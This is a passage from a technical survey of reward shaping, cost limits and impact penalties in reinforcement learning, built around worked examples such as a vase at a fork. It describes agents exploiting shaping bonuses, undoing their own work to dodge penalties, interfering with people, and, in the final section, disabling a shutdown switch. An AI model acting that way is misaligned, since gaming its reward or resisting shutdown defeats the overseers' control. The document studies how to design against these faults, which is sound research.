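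A second test used a cliff-edge grid that an agent can solve without any bonus. The agent with no bonus learned the best route in about 500 episodes, and the one with a plain curiosity bonus took around 4,000 to reach similar rewards. In the final test, only the agents with no bonus or with repayment after 1 step took the shortest route in all ten runs.

### Correcting the bonus with value estimates

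Deducting bonuses at the end of an episode stops working when episodes are long. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first move of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, encountered this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, where agents trained with the deduction at the end never scored a point.

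Their alternative is action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which corrects the bonus with the learner's value estimates. The learner keeps separate estimates for the task reward, V_E and Q_E, and for the bonus, V_I. For each move it computes

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s') − F

Ω is the correction that would make the action exactly as good as the policy's average, counting both task reward and bonus. If the action is worse than average for the task alone, the method adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number, so the action stays worse than average. If the action is average or better for the task alone, the method adds max(0, Ω), so the action stays at least average.

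ADOPS works without episodes and allows bonuses that depend on later actions. However, its proof requires accurate value estimates and assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state gives a policy that is at least as good under the old policy's value function and strictly better under the new one's. If the environment drifts, the corrections will preserve the old ranking of actions until the estimates are accurate again.

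In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than a plain curiosity bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for a version that phases the correction in during training (p = 0.038, 20 runs). Repayment after 1 step did significantly worse than the plain bonus. An adapted form of PIES did well early on, then declined as its bonus faded towards zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

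### In what sense invariance is a safety measure

The 2024 paper describes taking back the bonus as a "safety measure" against agents that exploit it. It claims that an agent that has converged to an optimal policy can't be exploiting the added term, because no policy gains anything from that term over a whole episode. An agent like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle could ride in circles, but it would lose every bonus it collected.

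This protection applies only to agents that have finished learning, and Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent learning slowly. They note that taking the bonus back late makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run, so the bonus guides the agent for longer. A safety term designed to work this way would depend on the agent not making that discovery.

### Feeding an impact penalty through these methods

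In all of these methods, the added term can be a penalty or a bonus. At the fork, suppose the task reward has no term for vases, so the two routes return 9 and 7.29, and the added term is −3 for breaking the vase.

| Method | Short route (breaks vase) | Long route | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 6 | 7.29 | long route |
| 2015 advice conversion | 6 | 7.29 | long route |
| The same, corrected | 9 | 7.29 | short route |
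| PIES, after fading | 9 | 7.29 | short route |
| PBIM | 9 | 7.29 | short route |
| ADOPS | 6 | just under 6 | short route |

Only the conversion whose guarantee turned out to be false still protects the vase. Once its second table has settled, the agent receives the original penalty. With the correction, the agent adds 3 back to the short route when it chooses, so the vase is no longer protected.

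Under PIES, the agent compares 9 − 3ξ with 7.29. It goes round the vase at first, then switches to the short route when ξ falls below 0.57, a little over two-fifths of the way through the fade-out. PIES could therefore reduce breakages early in training, but the designer would have to expect them to start later, even if the environment stayed the same.

PBIM subtracts 3 when the vase breaks and adds 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33 on the move into the goal, which is worth 3 when discounted to the start. It adds back the earlier penalties however the episode ends, even if the ending is harmful. Suppose an agent in the lava grid loses 0.1 on each of five moves beside the lava and then steps in. With γ = 0.99, PBIM adds back about 0.52 on that last step. Any penalty for the step into the lava itself disappears, because the amount added back replaces the last move's own term.

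The adjustment ADOPS makes depends on the agent's current route. If the agent goes round the vase, ADOPS adds back 1.29 of the penalty, which makes the two routes equal. If the agent breaks the vase, ADOPS takes slightly more than 1.29 off the long route, which puts that route just below 6 and in effect penalises the agent for sparing the vase. Going round is therefore an unstable policy in the sense of the proof, and the agent drifts towards the short route and stays there.

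### Potentials from language and vision models

A bad potential can't change which policy is optimal, so a designer might let an unreliable source supply it. Two methods from 2026 take the potential's values from AI models that read text or images.

In the first, by Müller and Kudenko, the designer writes a short description of the goal. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's experience and labels which is closer to that goal. A second network learns a score that fits these labels, and the scaled score serves as the potential. As new labels come in, the program retrains the network and recomputes the potential before and after every stored move, which is the sound way to handle old data.

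The model's judgements were poor, with accuracy between 48% and 75% on seven simulated robot tasks, while always choosing the same image would give 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The potentials still sped up learning in the five tasks with better judgements and helped slightly in the two where accuracy was no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's judgements with labels that were all wrong, the agents still learned the task. In three tasks, adding the learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning a good policy.

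Because of the same robustness, if the designer added "without breaking anything" to the description, the trained agent would ignore even accurate judgements from the model about breakage, as it ignores the wrong labels.

The second method, in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, has a language model split a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close each state is to the current subgoal g. The shaping term is γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g), and the paper argues that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the scores are. But both potentials in the term use the same subgoal. If the agent completes g on arriving in s', the next shaping term subtracts Φ(s', g'), where g' is the new subgoal, so the two potentials for s' don't cancel. If γ = 0.9 and s' scores 1 for the finished subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent keeps 0.9 each time. This is an ordinary bonus for completing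 subgoals, which can change the optimal policy. Replacing γΦ(s', g) with γΦ(s', g') when the subgoal changes would fix this.

The paper's numerical check wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it uses a three-state task in which no subgoal changes. The check also doesn't follow the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. It sets the potential to 1 everywhere, which gives the start state a shaped value of 0.71, compared with a task value of 0.9. With zero potential at the end, the shaped value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The extra 0.81 is a leftover boundary term, which happens not to change the best policy in such a small task. The paper also has no results on learning with the shaping term, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on the available computers and the pilot experiment ran with shaping switched off.

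A term can also contain a difference of potentials and carry no guarantee. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on tasks with many steps, such as online shopping. It sets the potential of a situation to the average return of all the attempts that passed through it, and uses the differences to judge single actions within failed attempts. The differences go into the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages an action, rather than into the reward. Zheng and colleagues state that this does not give policy invariance. Invariance fails because each action is judged only on its own difference, so a later refund counts towards a later action. If the vase potential of −3 were used this way without further rescaling, it would take 2.7 off the advantage of the short route, which leads by only 1.71, and the agent would learn to go round.

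## Several objectives and safety constraints

So far, every safety term has been part of the reward, so the agent could trade harm for task reward at some rate. A designer can instead treat harm separately from the reward, as a second objective or as a cost with a limit. Either approach can make a fully trained agent spare the vase. Potentials can still help such an agent learn, but shaping shifts the returns. This shift is harmless with a single reward but can matter when a designer compares objectives or checks a cost against a limit.

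### Rewards with several components

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives one reward per objective after each move, and a policy has a separate value for each objective. If a safety objective gives −1 for breaking a vase, the task and safety values at the fork are (9, −1) for the short route and (7.29, 0) for the long one.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither route dominates the other. A third route that returned 7 and broke the vase would be worth (7, −1), so both other routes would dominate it. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

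The agent can follow only one policy, so someone has to choose a point on the front. This is usually done by scalarisation, which combines the values into a single number. Linear scalarisation uses a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 on the task and λ on the vase, the short route scores 9 − λ and the long one 7.29, which is the same comparison as with a plain penalty. The designer can train agents with many weights to see several points on the front before choosing one.

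A weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front, though. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and looks for one of ten treasures. Each move gives a reward of −1 on the time objective. The more valuable treasures take more moves to reach, so all ten are on the Pareto front. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one move, another is worth 50 and takes 14, and the largest is worth 124 and takes 19.

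Suppose the designer subtracts k units of treasure for each move. These three treasures then score 1 − k, 50 − 14k and 124 − 19k. The treasure worth 50 beats the nearest one only if k is below 3.8, and it beats the largest only if k is above 14.8, so no value of k makes it the best choice.

### Shaping leaves the front unchanged

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that potential-based shaping does not alter the Pareto front. Each objective c can have its own potential Φ_c. The proof for a single reward applies to each objective separately, so for every policy

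V'_c(s₀) = V_c(s₀) − Φ_c(s₀)

Shaping lowers every policy's return on objective c by the same amount, so it can't change which of two policies is better on that objective, or which policies dominate which. As before, the potential has to be zero when an episode ends. To ensure this, Mannion and colleagues suggest adding an extra move at the end of every episode, into a state with zero potential. That move carries a shaping reward but no task reward.

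They tested the result in Deep Sea Treasure, using Q-learning with 100 different weightings of the two objectives and averaging over 30 runs. A good potential, added to the treasure reward, led the submarine past the smaller treasures towards the largest one. A deliberately bad potential, added to the weighted sum, pulled it towards the upper right corner, far from any treasure.

The agents ended up with the same two policies, one that fetches the nearest treasure and one that fetches the largest, whether they used the good potential, the bad one or none. In a second version of the game, with treasure values that allow a weighted sum to find the whole front, they learned all ten policies in all three cases. In both versions, the good potential sped up learning and the bad one slowed it.

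In the original version, agents with the good potential also tried more of the front early in training, including policies that are not optimal under any weighting of the objectives, but they later dropped these policies. Shaping may therefore lead an agent to a good compromise for a while, but a designer has to change how the agent chooses between objectives to keep it there.

Mannion and colleagues leave open whether it is better to shape each objective or the weighted sum. They expect separate potentials to suit largely unrelated objectives. A single potential may work better for closely related objectives, or in complex tasks where separate potentials are hard to design.

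### A shift that reverses the choice

The theorem covers which policies are on the front, but not which of them a given rule will pick. In an invented example, a balanced policy is worth 4 for the task and 4 for safety, and a cautious policy is worth 3 and 6. The designer doesn't want the agent to do badly on either objective, so the rule ranks policies by the smaller of their two values and picks the balanced one. Shaping the safety objective with a potential that is 3 at the start lowers both safety values by 3, and the same rule then picks the cautious policy.

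| Policy | Original values | Smaller value | Shaped values | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | (4, 1) | 1 |
| Cautious | (3, 6) | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 |

The rule picks the balanced policy without shaping and the cautious one with it. Neither policy dominates the other in either case, so shaping leaves the front intact. Shaping can also push the choice the other way. If the true values were (4, 1) and (3, 3), a potential of −3 at the start would raise them to (4, 4) and (3, 6), and the agent would give up the cautious policy.

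A weighted sum avoids this problem because shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. With equal weights, the totals fall from 8 and 9 to 5 and 6, and the cautious policy stays ahead. Multiplying the values can reverse the ranking. If shaping lowers both task values by 2, the products fall from 16 and 18 to 8 and 6.

A designer who is comparing finished policies can solve this problem by adding Φ_c(s₀) back to each value before applying the rule. The problem is harder if the agent has to apply the rule as it acts. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, note that under a non-linear rule the best policy depends on the rewards collected so far as well as on the current state. For example, an agent that is already doing well on the task may need to focus on safety.

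If the agent's running total includes shaping rewards, the total after t moves is off by γ^tΦ_c(s_t) − Φ_c(s₀), an error that varies with the agent's position. The total should therefore include only the original rewards.

A designer who still wants to add a hint can shape the rule's final score instead. Peng, Tian and Fain derive a version of the Bellman equation for non-linear rules in which the value depends on the time and the accumulated rewards. If the state includes both, the rule's score at the end of the episode can serve as a single reward, and the ordinary theorem applies to a potential-based term added to it.

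### Several agents

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing policy alone. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes the return of each of the remaining agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same.

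Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two robots have to carry a table together, either through a clear hall or through a slightly shorter hall full of vases. Each robot does best to go the way the other goes, so both choices are equilibria. A potential that is higher in the clear hall may lead the robots to settle there. Neither then gains by switching on its own, even after it has learned that the shaping rewards cancel out.

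When several agents learn together, a potential can permanently change their trained behaviour by changing which equilibrium they settle on. The designer can't rely on this to prevent harm, because shaping doesn't remove the harmful equilibrium. Mannion and colleagues note that agents with an unsuitable potential can settle on worse joint policies than agents with none. They also tested shaping on a power-scheduling problem where the aims were to reduce fuel costs and emissions. Nine agents each controlled a generator, and a tenth generator made up any shortfall. Shaping changed which joint policies the agents learned, although the true Pareto front stayed the same.

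### Cost limits and Lagrange multipliers

This section uses the notation for constrained MDPs from *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026). J is a policy's expected return, J_c is its expected discounted cost, and d is the limit on that cost.

Suppose the constraint at the fork allows an average of at most 0.1 broken vases per episode. Always taking the short route breaks one vase per episode, which exceeds the limit. The best permitted policy takes the short route, and so breaks the vase, in 10% of episodes. Its average return is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 7.46. A designer who wants no broken vases has to set the limit to 0. *RECREG* raises the general objection that such limits hold only on average, so they can't guarantee that a violation never happens.

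The usual way to train an agent under a limit is with a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises J − λJ_c, as it would with a fixed penalty, but the training program keeps adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

To set a fixed penalty at the fork, the designer has to know that the long route becomes better at 1.71. The updates move the multiplier to around this value without the designer having to know it. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent always switches at once to the better route. While the agent breaks the vase, λ rises by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per update and reaches 1.80 after four updates. The agent then goes round the vase, and λ falls by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per update. When λ reaches 1.70, the agent breaks the vase again.

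From then on, the agent breaks the vase during one of every ten updates, so its average cost is exactly 0.1. But at any moment its policy either always breaks the vase or never does, so the deployed agent's behaviour depends on when training stops.

The multiplier's advantage is that it adapts. If the goal were worth 100 instead of 10, the short route would be ahead by 17.1, and a fixed penalty of 3 would no longer protect the vase. The multiplier would keep rising until it passed 17.1.

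Belouadah and colleagues describe the same kind of oscillation in larger problems. The multiplier reacts late, so agents behave unsafely while it is small and too cautiously once it has grown. Fixed penalties don't have this delay, but they need careful tuning. Their method, CSPO, adds a correction whenever the cost is above the limit. The correction is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy, because a big step there might overshoot. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO brought agents back under the limit faster than earlier methods and preserved more of the reward.

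The experiments in *RECREG* show both difficulties. A Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty weight of 10 crossed a slippery grid with lava and stayed safe in 99.8% of episodes. With the same weight in a small Pac-Man game, it was safe in only 88% of episodes, against a target of 99%. In the lava grid, two methods with multipliers were safe in 94% and 96% of episodes, against a target of 95%, but their agents never reached the goal.

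### Moving the limit with the potential

Costs can be as sparse as rewards, and an agent may need many violations to learn what causes them. A designer can give earlier warning by adding γΦ_c(s') − Φ_c(s) to the cost, with a potential that is higher near danger. Moving towards the danger then adds to the cost, and backing away reduces it. The shaped cost return is

J'_c = J_c − Φ_c(s₀)

Shaping shifts the cost of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of two policies has the lower cost. But the limit is a fixed number, so the shift changes which policies meet it. If the potential is 0.5 at the start and the limit stays at 0.1, a policy with a true cost of 0.6 has a shaped cost of 0.1 and is allowed. At the fork, the agent could then break the vase in 60% of episodes instead of 10%.

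To allow the same policies as before, the designer has to lower the limit to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. This looks like a mistake because real costs are never negative, so somebody may later "correct" it. The opposite error is easier to notice. If the potential is −0.5 at the start and the limit stays at 0.1, the true cost would have to be −0.4 or less. No policy can achieve this, so the multiplier would grow without bound.

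It is simpler to keep the limit unchanged and compare it with the original cost. The multiplier update needs only the average cost, which the program can compute from unshaped costs while the agent learns from shaped ones. Another option is to choose a potential that is zero at both the start and the end.

With a fixed penalty weight, the shift doesn't change how policies rank, because it raises every policy's score by the same λΦ_c(s₀). If λ changes during training, −λΦ_c acts as a dynamic potential, so the program should either update λ only between episodes or pair the versions as described in the previous section.

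The discount factor in the shaping term also has to match the one used in the limit. If the limit applies to the undiscounted number of violations in an episode, the matching factor is 1. Suppose the designer uses 0.99 instead, and the agent spends 1,000 steps in states with a potential of 0.5. The shaping term then lowers the cost by 0.005 per step, or 5 in total, so an agent with 30 violations would appear to meet a limit of 25.

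### Experiments with shaped costs

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, were early users of cost shaping. They wrote each safety rule as a pattern of forbidden behaviour, such as moving left, right, left and right in succession. An automaton tracked how much of the pattern the agent had completed. They were concerned that a sparse cost with a large penalty would make agents too cautious early in training, so they added a potential over the automaton's states:

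Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/b)

T(q) is the expected number of steps from automaton state q to the next violation, and b is the episode length divided by the cost limit. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, b is 40, so the potential is 0.5 when T(q) is 40 and 0.25 when T(q) is 80. The program estimated T(q) from the agent's recent behaviour and revised it only between episodes, so the potential stayed fixed within each episode.

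Cost shaping had limited benefits. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, it improved the return at a given level of cost only when the penalty weight was small. Telling the agent which state the automaton was in helped at every weight. Quint and colleagues also tested eight combinations of Atari game and safety rule. The settings with the fewest violations used the shaped cost in three combinations, and the settings with the highest reward also used it in three.

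This potential is never above 1. If the shaping term has a weight of 1 and the discount factors match, it would shift a limit of 25 by at most 1, even without an adjustment. A shift of 1 would make a limit of 0.1 meaningless.

*RECREG* tested two potentials of this type, with the mixed results described earlier. The task was a 15-by-15 grid in which one action in ten did not have its intended effect, and a 22-state automaton tracked the safety rule. One potential, calculated automatically, gave higher values to automaton states closer to a violation and destabilised training. The other counted the steps back to the automaton's initial state and helped. *RECREG* concludes that small changes to the cost can upset the balance that a fixed penalty strikes between safety and the task.

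A mismatched discount may have contributed. *RECREG* does not discount costs until a violation occurs, but its shaping term includes γ. With γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in an automaton state with a potential of 1 receives a cost of −0.01 per step, or −2.5 over the 250 steps of an episode. The negative cost rewards the agent for staying close to a violation. But the potential that helped has the same mismatch, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

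A designer can also use a potential to shape only the task reward, leaving the cost unshaped. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) does this. In one of its examples, a cart has to carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle. The pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track. Each of these safety requirements has its own limit and its own cost, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The task reward is 1 at the target. The potential adds hints about all the requirements, ranked with safety first, then the target, then comfort.

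The potential doesn't change the costs, so each limit is still roughly the highest acceptable probability of failure. The comfort requirement, to keep the pole close to vertical, conflicts with the task because the cart has to let the pole tip to pass under the obstacle. A designer who wants comfort to shape the final behaviour, and not just guide learning, would have to include it in the reward or give it its own limit.

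### A limit on the loss of task return

A cost limit caps the harm, however much task return the agent has to give up. A designer can instead cap the loss of task return and minimize harm within that limit. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) takes this approach to side effects. Its method ranks the objectives lexicographically, with the task first and side effects second, but lets the agent give up a stated amount of task return, called the slack, to reduce side effects.

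At the fork, the best task return is 9. With a slack of 2, any policy that returns at least 7 is acceptable, and the least harmful of these is the long route, which returns 7.29. With a slack of 1, the agent can't take the long route every time, however valuable the vase is. With a slack of 0, the agent can only break ties between policies that have the best task return, as with the very small penalty described earlier.

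The designer doesn't have to list the side effects in advance, because the agent learns a penalty function for them after deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in three domains and found that it reduced side effects. A longer paper from the same year, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, adds that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases. Even if these biases make the penalty function badly wrong, the slack keeps the agent from losing more task return than the designer allowed, but it doesn't protect things that the feedback missed.

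Absolute slack fits well with potential-based shaping. Shaping the task reward shifts all returns by the same amount, so a slack of 2 still allows a loss of 2. Percentage slack would not be safe. Without shaping, a slack of 20% requires a return of at least 7.2 at the fork, which the long route achieves. With a potential of 4 at the start, the two routes return 5 and 3.29, so a slack of 20% requires at least 4, which rules out the long route.

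Learning under these rules is harder than learning from a single reward. Suppose the agent meets two forks in a row, each detour lowers the return by 1.71, and the slack is 2. The agent can spare one vase but not both, so the right choice at the second fork depends on what it did at the first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation doesn't apply to lexicographic tasks. The few earlier learning methods were therefore heuristics without guarantees, and some could fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes that improve performance in many cases.

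Other researchers have extended the approach to groups of agents, whose actions may be harmful only in combination. For instance, one robot stopped in a corridor might leave room to pass, while two stopped side by side might block it. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, combined Q-learning with slack and human feedback for such cases. In two domains, agents that cooperated to avoid side effects did better than agents that did not.

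A single agent at the fork avoids the vase only because the designer has made the vase's safety a separate objective, set a limit on the cost of breaking it, or allowed some slack in the task return. Potentials can only help the agent learn to go around the vase.

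## Designing an impact penalty that does change behaviour

A cost limit or a slack works only if somebody has defined the harm to count, and at the fork the designer knew about the vase. Often the task reward is incomplete in ways nobody has noticed. The designer then wants a term that discourages change in general and makes a different policy optimal. With an impact penalty, the agent's reward for each move is

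R − λ·d(s, b)

where s is the state after the move, b is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and λ is the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues separate the choice of b from the choice of d because they cause different faults. A bad baseline can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people or to undo its own work. With a bad deviation measure, breaking a hundred vases may cost no more than breaking one.

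### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock's moving hands. The agent can reduce the penalty by stopping the clock, just as it took the sushi away from the hungry person.

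*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines an incentive to interfere by setting the task reward to zero, so that the agent earns only the safety term. The term creates this incentive if some policy then scores higher than the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes this incentive in the sushi case because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. "Doing nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched the system on, or that the agent always picks a "no-op", an action with no effect. These can differ, since a robot standing idle in a doorway still blocks it.

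This baseline has its own fault, called offsetting, which led the agent in the earlier example to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. If the intact vase counts as a deviation of 1 on every later move and γ = 0.9, the penalty for leaving it safe totals 10λ. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the penalty ends as soon as the vase breaks, and the agent has already collected its reward.

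Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, when it makes the move that earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

Each baseline depends on an assumption about why the world is in good order. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that people have already arranged things well. A designer who uses inaction since the start assumes that processes already under way will lead somewhere good. The stepwise version allows for people who keep adjusting things in response to the agent.

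Comparing only the present states misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one move later, and by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state and compares the results.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later moments, weighting the moment k moves ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it breaks two moves later. If each moment counts as 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards, the rollout from the actual state has a value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, and the one from the baseline has a value of 1. The deviation is 0.81, whereas comparing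 only the present states would give 0.

Rollouts require a model of the environment and assume that the agent does nothing after its action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) objects that an agent about to jump is then penalised for a fall it would have prevented by landing properly. The paper suggests rollouts that follow a policy other than inaction, such as the agent's own.

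### When the agent should undo something

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to undo an earlier action, including the useful ones. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation continues with the door open. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it takes an extra move and, if the deviation measure counts every change, brings a second penalty for saving the vase. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the door stays closed and the vase intact in that baseline,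 so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more serious case. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car will keep rolling unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent receives the stepwise penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates. By the time the car reaches the light, the collision is the default outcome, so stopping would probably incur a penalty.

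Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the point of the task, a distinction neither baseline makes. The agent opened the door only to leave, so it should close it afterwards. It took the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking, so it should not put it back.

Krakovna proposes measuring deviation from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, and using the task reward to preserve the results of the task. Instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, the agent would earn 1 for every move on which the vase is whole. If the deviation is 1 per move, the agent leaves the vase off the belt as long as λ is below 1.

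Lindner and colleagues raise three problems with this. A reward large enough to protect the result of the task may also outweigh the penalty for other damage in the same states. Many tasks have no end point and produce rewards throughout. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. They prefer to use a causal model of the task, in which the agent must not undo anything that follows from reaching the goal but may undo its other effects. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

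Vika also describes a hybrid in which the inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. This assumes that task rewards are rare and that the reward contains no shaping terms. A designer who adds potential-based shaping as a hint would have to exclude it from the signal that triggers the restart, or the baseline would restart on almost every move.

The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed, so the state must include the step count for the penalised task to remain an MDP. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state and action.

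### Measuring the deviation

We can compare deviation measures using a shelf with two vases. In one move, the agent can break either vase or topple the shelf and break both. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are four states, and nobody can mend a broken vase. The baseline is the state with both vases whole, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Deviation measure | One vase broken | Both broken |
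|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.475 | 0.7 |
| Attainable utility, scaled | 0.5 | 1 |
| Future tasks (reward lost) | 0.475 | 0.7 |

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let reach(x, y) be the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of moves it takes. If y is out of reach, the value is 0. Then

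d = 1 − reach(s, b)

The agent can't restore a broken vase, so the first breakage raises the deviation to its maximum, and breaking the second vase adds no penalty. If the task itself requires an irreversible step, the penalty therefore doesn't discourage further damage. The 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that has to break an egg and would incur no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

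Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as the remedy, averages the loss of access to every state y:

d = average over y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

From the baseline, reach is 1 for the baseline itself and 0.9 for each of the other three states. After the first vase breaks, the agent can no longer reach the state with both vases whole or the one with only the second broken, so it loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, or 0.475 on average over the four states. Toppling the shelf loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, or an average of 0.7. With a discount factor of 1, the measure would count only irreversible losses, while a lower factor also adds a small penalty for changes that take time to reverse.

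Attainable utility preservation (AUP), by Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Q_i(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the no-op. The penalised reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅)

Suppose two auxiliary rewards each track a different vase, giving 1 for every move that ends with that vase whole. If the agent does nothing, it can still earn 10 from each. Breaking one vase lowers the total it can earn from 20 to 10, and toppling the shelf, which breaks both, lowers it to 0.

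The auxiliary rewards don't need to describe what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, hypothesising that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are linked. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of many goals, probably including the unknown correct one. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that set out the idea, includes a theorem to this effect for an agent with all computable utility functions as its auxiliary set. For such an agent, an action that changes how well it can pursue its own goal must also change how well it can pursue at least one other. AUP also takes less computation than relative reachability, which needs a value for every pair of states.

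The future-task method gives a reward for preserving options. It assumes that after the current task the agent may get another in the same world, starting from whatever state it has left behind. The added reward is

β · D · Σ F(i) V_i

where F(i) is the probability of task i and β plays the role of λ. D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach some goal state, so in the simplest version V_i = γ^n, where n is the number of moves to that goal.

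That version encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose the world changes permanently from state x₀ to state x₁ if the agent does nothing, but the agent can keep it at x₀. If both states are equally likely to be future goals, the rewards after the first moment total 0.45β for doing nothing and 0.855β for keeping the world at x₀.

To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have reached the goal, so in a deterministic world

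V_i = γ^max(n, n')

where n' is the reference agent's distance. If the goal is 5 moves away for the agent and 3 for the reference, the credit is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of the 0.73 that inaction would have preserved. If the agent is only 2 moves away, it still gets 0.73. And if the reference agent can't reach the goal because somebody has eaten the sushi, the credit is 0 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to take the dish.

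In deterministic worlds, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. On the shelf, the average credit falls from 0.925 to 0.45 or 0.225, which are the losses in the table. The proof that the agent never gains by interfering also covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose a person who walks in knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone when that would happen and still avoid breaking the vase when it wouldn't, so the baseline has to contain the same chance events as the actual run. A simulator can replay its random numbers, but it is unclear how to reproduce chance events in the real world.

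### Losses only, or every change

Relative reachability and the future-task reward count only lost options, while AUP also counts gains, so it penalises an agent for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues include gains because of cases like shutdown. Suppose a person is about to switch the agent off, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every move on which the agent is on. Disabling the switch raises the attainable return from 0 to 10. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for this, but AUP counts a change of 10.

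The comparison has to look far enough ahead for this to work. If the shutdown is two moves away, an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next move, so Turner and colleagues calculate a one-step penalty of only 1 for disabling it immediately. A rollout that continues until the shutdown restores the full difference.

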